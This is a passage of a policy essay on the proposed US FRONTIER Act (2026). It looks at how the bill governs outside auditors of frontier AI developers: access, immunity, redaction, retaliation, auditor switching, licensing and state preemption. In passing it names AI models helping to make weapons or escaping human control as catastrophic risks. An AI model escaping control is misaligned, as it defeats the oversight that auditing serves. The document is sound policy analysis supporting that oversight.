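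The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Its auditors took standard air and water measurements that someone else could repeat, whereas AI evaluators do not yet have agreed methods for most of the risks they study. Few evaluators can assess a frontier model, so a random draw might have only two or three names to choose from.

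Whoever assigns evaluators would also need protection from political pressure, because an official who chooses the evaluator can pass over a critic as quietly as a company can. Assignment also works only if the company must admit the evaluator it is given, which no voluntary arrangement can ensure.

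## Laws and bills on licensed AI auditors

A law can give an auditor a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw. The most detailed American proposal for such a law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill would require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors, some of whom would need a government licence. It protects auditors fairly well while they gather evidence, but does very little for them after they report something the company or the government dislikes.

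In September, the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted the committee to take it up that month (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On September 15, OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, including the mandatory audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The next day, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote and said it might not come until next year (Mark, *No AI regulation until next year*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce a new one.

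### Compliance auditors and IVOs

The bill creates two kinds of auditor. Under section 4(c), a "large frontier developer" must hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. A developer falls into this category if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

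Under section 5, a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO needs a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It reports at least every six months on whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough.

Suppose a company promises to test how much each model can help with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above 80%. A compliance auditor would check that the company ran the test and respected the limit. An IVO could conclude that the test was too easy or that 80% was too high.

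The IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve certain model behavior, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping human control. The IVO can recommend changes but cannot stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the bill leaves the first decision about releasing a dangerous model to the company that wants to sell it.

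The table compares what the bill gives each kind of auditor.

| | Compliance auditor, section 4(c) | IVO, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records, staff and systems | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on pay that depends on the result | Yes | Not in the bill, though Commerce must write conflict-of-interest rules |
| Who sends the report to the government | The developer, after redacting it | The IVO, at the same time as it sends the developer a copy |
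| Report must disclose limits on access | No, only the methods and the kind of information reviewed | Yes |
| Official can review redactions on request | No | Yes, within 30 days |
| Immunity from lawsuits | None | For catastrophic harm only |
| Ban on retaliation | None | None |
| Rules on replacing the auditor | None | None |

### What the protections are worth

The right of access is the bill's best protection. A developer that withholds records from either kind of auditor risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But auditors cannot sue to enforce this right themselves. They have to persuade the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, to act.

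A developer may also stop a compliance auditor from copying documents or taking notes, and may require her to do all her reading on its premises. These rules would make leaks less likely, but would leave her with little evidence if the company later disputed her findings. The bill gives developers less freedom with IVOs, on whom they may impose only "reasonable" security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

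The ban on results-based pay stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still pay a strict auditor in full and then hire a different one.

Anthropic could redact METR's assessment before anyone else saw it. Section 5 would improve on current practice by having the IVO send its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could redact only the public version, but it could still press the IVO to soften a draft, since the bill has no rule about showing drafts to the developer.

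The public would depend heavily on the developer, which publishes both kinds of report and writes the summary of the findings. The developer may redact trade secrets, its methods of preventing risks and anything that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The Under Secretary reviews a redaction in an IVO's report only if a federal or state official considers it too broad, and the IVO cannot ask for a review. The public cannot obtain the full report through a records request either, because the bill exempts it from the Freedom of Information Act.

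If the company's summary made an unfavorable report sound reassuring, the IVO could refer the matter to the attorney general. But it would have no right to correct the summary in public, and its confidentiality agreement might forbid it from doing so. METR, by contrast, was able to publish its criticism of Anthropic's August report.

### What the immunity covers

Section 5(q) makes a licensed IVO immune from all claims for loss that results from or relates to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. Suppose an IVO concludes that a model has adequate safeguards, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. The victims' families would normally try to show that the IVO had been careless, but under the bill, showing carelessness or even recklessness would not be enough to hold it liable.

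The families could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the bill defines by reference to a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The families would have to prove all of this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They would lose if the IVO had complied with its duties under section 5 and the Commerce Department's rules.

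They also could not demand the IVO's documents until it had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on its request. This would spare the IVO the most expensive part of a weak lawsuit, but it would be hard on families with a good case, because the best evidence of what the IVO's staff intended would probably be in the IVO's own files.

The immunity's scope is odd in places. It has no exception for property damage, so a city that lost $2 billion of infrastructure could recover nothing from an IVO that had taken a bribe. Yet an accident that injured 30 people and did little other damage would apparently not count as catastrophic, so the IVO could face an ordinary negligence suit. The clause protects the organisation but does not mention the employee who signs the report. A subcontractor must accept the IVO's obligations, but the bill does not clearly give it the IVO's immunity.

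Compliance auditors get no immunity. There is a case for this, since checking whether a company kept its promises is a narrower job than judging whether a model is safe. But after a disaster, victims who could not sue the IVO would have a reason to sue the compliance auditor instead.

### Whether immunity would protect careless auditors

It would, and the sponsors seem to have accepted this in order to get anyone to do the work. Brundage and colleagues had warned that auditors with little capital might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Suppose an IVO has $30 million of its own and $20 million of insurance, and victims of a disaster win a $3 billion judgment against it. It could pay less than 2% of that. Liability for the rest would not make it more careful, because it would already be bankrupt, but might well make it decline the engagement.

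The first $50 million still matters, because an organisation that could lose everything it has will check its work, and its insurer will want to know how. Financial auditors manage without the near-total immunity in section 5(q). American investors can sue an accounting firm that knowingly or recklessly approved false accounts, and in some cases involving new securities they can sue over negligence. The section's delay of discovery does have a precedent in auditing, since federal law has generally delayed discovery in investors' suits since 1995 until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss.

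Without lawsuits, the main threat to a careless IVO is the loss of its licence. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so, although developers can pay up to $1 million a day for their own violations. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposed a conditional safe harbor, which would protect auditors from liability only if they met certain conditions. That seems a better design. An IVO that turned out to be wrong would still be protected, provided it had done the tests it promised and kept proper records. Capping damages at a multiple of the IVO's fees would also keep some deterrent without making the work uninsurable.

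AI auditors do not yet have settled professional standards, so if Commerce wrote strict conditions now, it might protect auditors who followed a poor method and leave those who tried a better one unprotected.

### A developer that sues over a critical report

The immunity protects an IVO from disaster victims who say its report was too lenient, but not from a developer who says it was too harsh. Suppose an IVO finds that a company's safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate. The company delays a model for three months, loses customers and sues the IVO for defamation, negligence and breach of confidence. Nobody has died, so the company's loss did not result from a catastrophic risk, and section 5(q) does not apply. Nor does the bill's delay on discovery, which covers only suits over wilful misconduct.

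An IVO that worries only about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to be lenient. But an IVO that overlooks a weakness also risks losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable risk, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. However, the Under Secretary may take years to discover the weakness, while the developer can sue the week after it receives a critical report.

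Ordinary law would help the IVO defend against some of these claims. American courts generally do not allow a defamation claim over a statement that the law required the defendant to make, and section 5 requires the IVO to report its findings to the government. A contract could not validly forbid that report. The company would also have trouble suing over the public version, since the company itself published it.

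The IVO would be much less safe if it disclosed more than the law required. A confidentiality agreement could cover its answers to a congressional committee, a statement to reporters that the company's summary was misleading, or a warning to a second developer about the same flaw. The company could also claim negligence, arguing that the IVO owed it, as a client, a duty to do the work competently. A state's anti-SLAPP law might let the IVO recover its legal fees, but the company could sue in a court that does not apply one.

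Congress could fix most of this by barring claims against an auditor over good-faith findings in a report the act requires. A company could still sue an auditor that invented results or published the company's source code.

### A developer that replaces its auditor

A company that only wanted a friendlier report would do better to change auditors than to sue, because a lawsuit would attract attention. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its auditor and does not require a reason for choosing a different one next time. The Act also does not fix the length of an engagement or require the developer to tell the government that it has dismissed an IVO. The new IVO's name would appear in the developer's next submission, but officials would have to work out for themselves why the developer had switched.

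Suppose the government has licensed four IVOs, and each has a 25% chance of accepting a certain weak safeguard. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. A company that could learn their views in preliminary conversations would probably find one that would accept the safeguard, even though any particular IVO would probably object.

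Financial auditors face the same problem, since companies choose and pay them too, but US law gives them several protections that AI auditors would lack. When a public company dismisses its auditor, it must announce the dismissal within four business days. It must also disclose any significant disagreements with the auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit during roughly the past two years. The company must then ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's disclosure, and file that letter publicly. A company can still dismiss a strict auditor, but investors will learn of the dismissal and the next auditor will know which issues to examine.

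Threatening to dismiss an auditor can also be illegal. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, forbids a company's officers and directors from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an auditor in order to make the company's financial statements misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has said that cancelling an audit engagement, or threatening to, can violate this rule. Officers also may not have someone else apply the pressure for them.

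Section 303 forbids pressure intended to produce a misleading statement, so it does not clearly cover punishing an auditor after the report is out. Only the SEC can enforce it in civil cases, so an auditor who has lost a client cannot sue under it. A version for AI would need to cover punishment for past reports as well as pressure over future ones. It would also need to define a misleading safety report, which is harder than defining a misleading financial statement because accounting rules are much more detailed.

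The FRONTIER Act would limit what a company could gain by switching IVOs. The government would already have the old IVO's report, and the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check its findings. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. These measures would help officials investigate a dismissal, but a notice like the one in finance would alert them that one had happened.

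Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Such records would also help in a dispute over a dismissal. If an IVO had recorded each objection when it raised it, a company would find it harder to claim later that it had changed auditors to save money.

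### An official who revokes the licence

An official could punish an IVO without a subpoena or a lawsuit by revoking its licence, because an IVO without one cannot do the work the bill requires. Section 3(c) requires the Commerce Department to write rules under which the Under Secretary must revoke a licence on certain findings. Some of the grounds are fairly concrete, such as a misleading application or a change that compromises the IVO's independence from the industry. Others leave much to the official's judgment, including a finding that technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. AI changes so quickly that an official could plausibly say this about almost any method.

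Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". A licensing system needs this power, because companies would otherwise keep hiring bad IVOs. But an official could also revoke a licence for the wrong reason, which raises the question of what the IVO could do about it.

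The bill gives developers much stronger procedural protections than it gives auditors. If the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order against a dangerous model, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and a decision within 30 days. Once the order is final, the developer can challenge it in court. The bill gives none of these protections to an IVO that is about to lose its licence, and mentions only expert panels to advise the Under Secretary. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who has no fixed term or protection from dismissal under the bill.

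General administrative law would fill part of the gap. A federal agency usually has to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking its licence, but it can skip this step if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. After a revocation, the IVO could ask a judge to overturn the decision as arbitrary or as retaliation for its speech. It might well win, but it might not survive without clients until the ruling. The misinformation researchers who challenged the State Department's visa policy waited four months for a ruling after they sued. The IVO's old reports would keep their immunity, because immunity depends on whether it had a licence when it did the assessment.

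### A board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues proposed a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees financial auditors in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. Firms must register with the board before auditing public companies. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, and can fine or bar a firm for bad work.

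Two of the board's features would help protect an AI auditor. First, the board must bring specific charges and let a firm defend itself before disciplining it. The firm can appeal to the SEC, which usually postpones the penalty, and then to a federal court. Second, the board gets most of its money from fees on public companies, set in proportion to their size, so it does not depend on any one company or on Congress's annual spending decisions.

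Regular inspections might matter even more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary might not learn that an IVO was careless until a model it had verified failed. An inspector who reread some of the IVO's files each year could find skipped tests before anyone was hurt. Inspections would also weaken the case for suing auditors, since victims would no longer be the only people with a reason to check the auditors' work.

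A board would still face political pressure. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, and another chairman left in 2025 at the request of a new SEC chairman. That year the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate did not agree. The Constitution also limits how far Congress can protect such a board. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had made the board's members very hard to dismiss. Even so, an official who wanted to remove a critical auditor through a board would have to get several members to agree and defend the decision at a hearing, whereas under section 3(c) one appointee could remove the auditor alone.

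The PCAOB also had the advantage of overseeing an established profession. AI auditing may have only a handful of firms to inspect, and many of the people qualified to inspect them probably work for those firms or for AI companies. A new board could begin by handling complaints and disciplining auditors, then add inspections as the field grows.

### What the sponsors dropped, and what states could add

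Obernolte and Trahan had released a longer draft on June 4, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included a section headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". The July bill has no such section. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office described the bill as part of the broader framework, so the sponsors may mean to pass the whistleblower rules separately.

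The loss matters to auditors mainly because of the people they interview. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the June provisions as protections for employee whistleblowers. An engineer who told an IVO that her company had skipped a safety test would want that protection. But restoring the section would not be enough to protect auditors themselves, because rules written for employees would do little for an auditing firm that lost its contract.

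The June draft also had licensed IVOs both check compliance and judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The July bill split the work, creating a class of compliance auditors outside the licensing system. These auditors don't have to fear losing a licence, but they also don't get the immunity or the right to report directly to the government.

Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the June draft would turn leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. The draft drew on frontier safety measures from California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois lawmakers had passed their measure, SB 315, in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. California's law, SB 53, does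 not require audits, because legislators removed a requirement for annual audits starting in 2030 before they passed the bill. SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so it does not cover outside auditors.

Two other California bills dealt with auditors directly, and neither became law in 2025. SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Its grounds for withdrawing approval were much like those in the FRONTIER Act, but it gave legal protection to developers instead, who could have used certification as a defence if a certified model injured someone. Developers would then have had a strong reason to look for a certifier likely to approve their models, and a certifier that refused would have had no special protection from them.

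AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have required auditors doing audits mandated by state law to enroll with a state agency. The agency would have published a list of them and accepted reports of misconduct. A company unhappy with an audit could have used this complaints system against the auditor, and the bill mainly addressed how auditors behave, not how companies treat them.

The FRONTIER Act could prevent states from giving auditors stronger protection. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in certain areas, including outside auditing of catastrophic risks. A state law that banned AI developers from punishing their auditors would arguably impose such an obligation. General laws that do not target AI developers, such as anti-SLAPP laws, would still be allowed. So would rules for auditors themselves, such as AB 1405's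 register, because the section restricts only obligations on developers.

The June draft would have restricted the states for three years, while the July version, as ARI pointed out, has no end date. Supporters of stronger auditing still generally preferred the July bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, had argued that Congress should not pass the June draft without narrowing its limits on state law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, welcomed the July bill's narrower limits and "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The provisions on access are strong, but if Congress neither protects auditors from retaliation nor lets states do so, auditors may have to wait for a second federal law to get that protection.

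### Whether licensing would exclude critics

To get a licence, an applicant must show that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. This test is demanding for any applicant. Some researchers believe that no existing method can show that a very capable model is safe, so they could not honestly submit such a plan. Yet a developer might learn more from them than from an IVO that thought safety was easy to show.

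The licence could also exclude small groups, which may not be able to afford the staff and paperwork. The bill lets an IVO hire specialists as subcontractors, so a two-person group could contribute without its own licence. The group would then depend on the IVO for work as well as on the developer for access. The independence requirement is sensible, but Commerce will have to decide how much contact with the industry to allow. A strict official could disqualify an evaluator for accepting free use of a model, even though most outside testing of frontier models relies on it.

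The bill does not prevent unlicensed people from testing models and publishing what they find. But a company could answer a critical study by pointing out that its licensed IVO had found no problem, and could tell researchers who ask for access that it already has an auditor. The bill gives unlicensed researchers no right of access and no immunity, so they would still rely on companies' voluntary safe harbors.

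A licence is still needed, but these are reasons to keep it narrow. Only a few organisations can see a company's most sensitive records without creating a security risk, and someone has to choose them. That choice becomes more dangerous if other laws or institutions treat the licence as a general mark of competence. For example, a state might offer legal protection only to licensed evaluators, or a university might refuse to defend an unlicensed one. An official who disliked a critic's work could then take away her legal defence by refusing her a licence, even though her work didn't require one.
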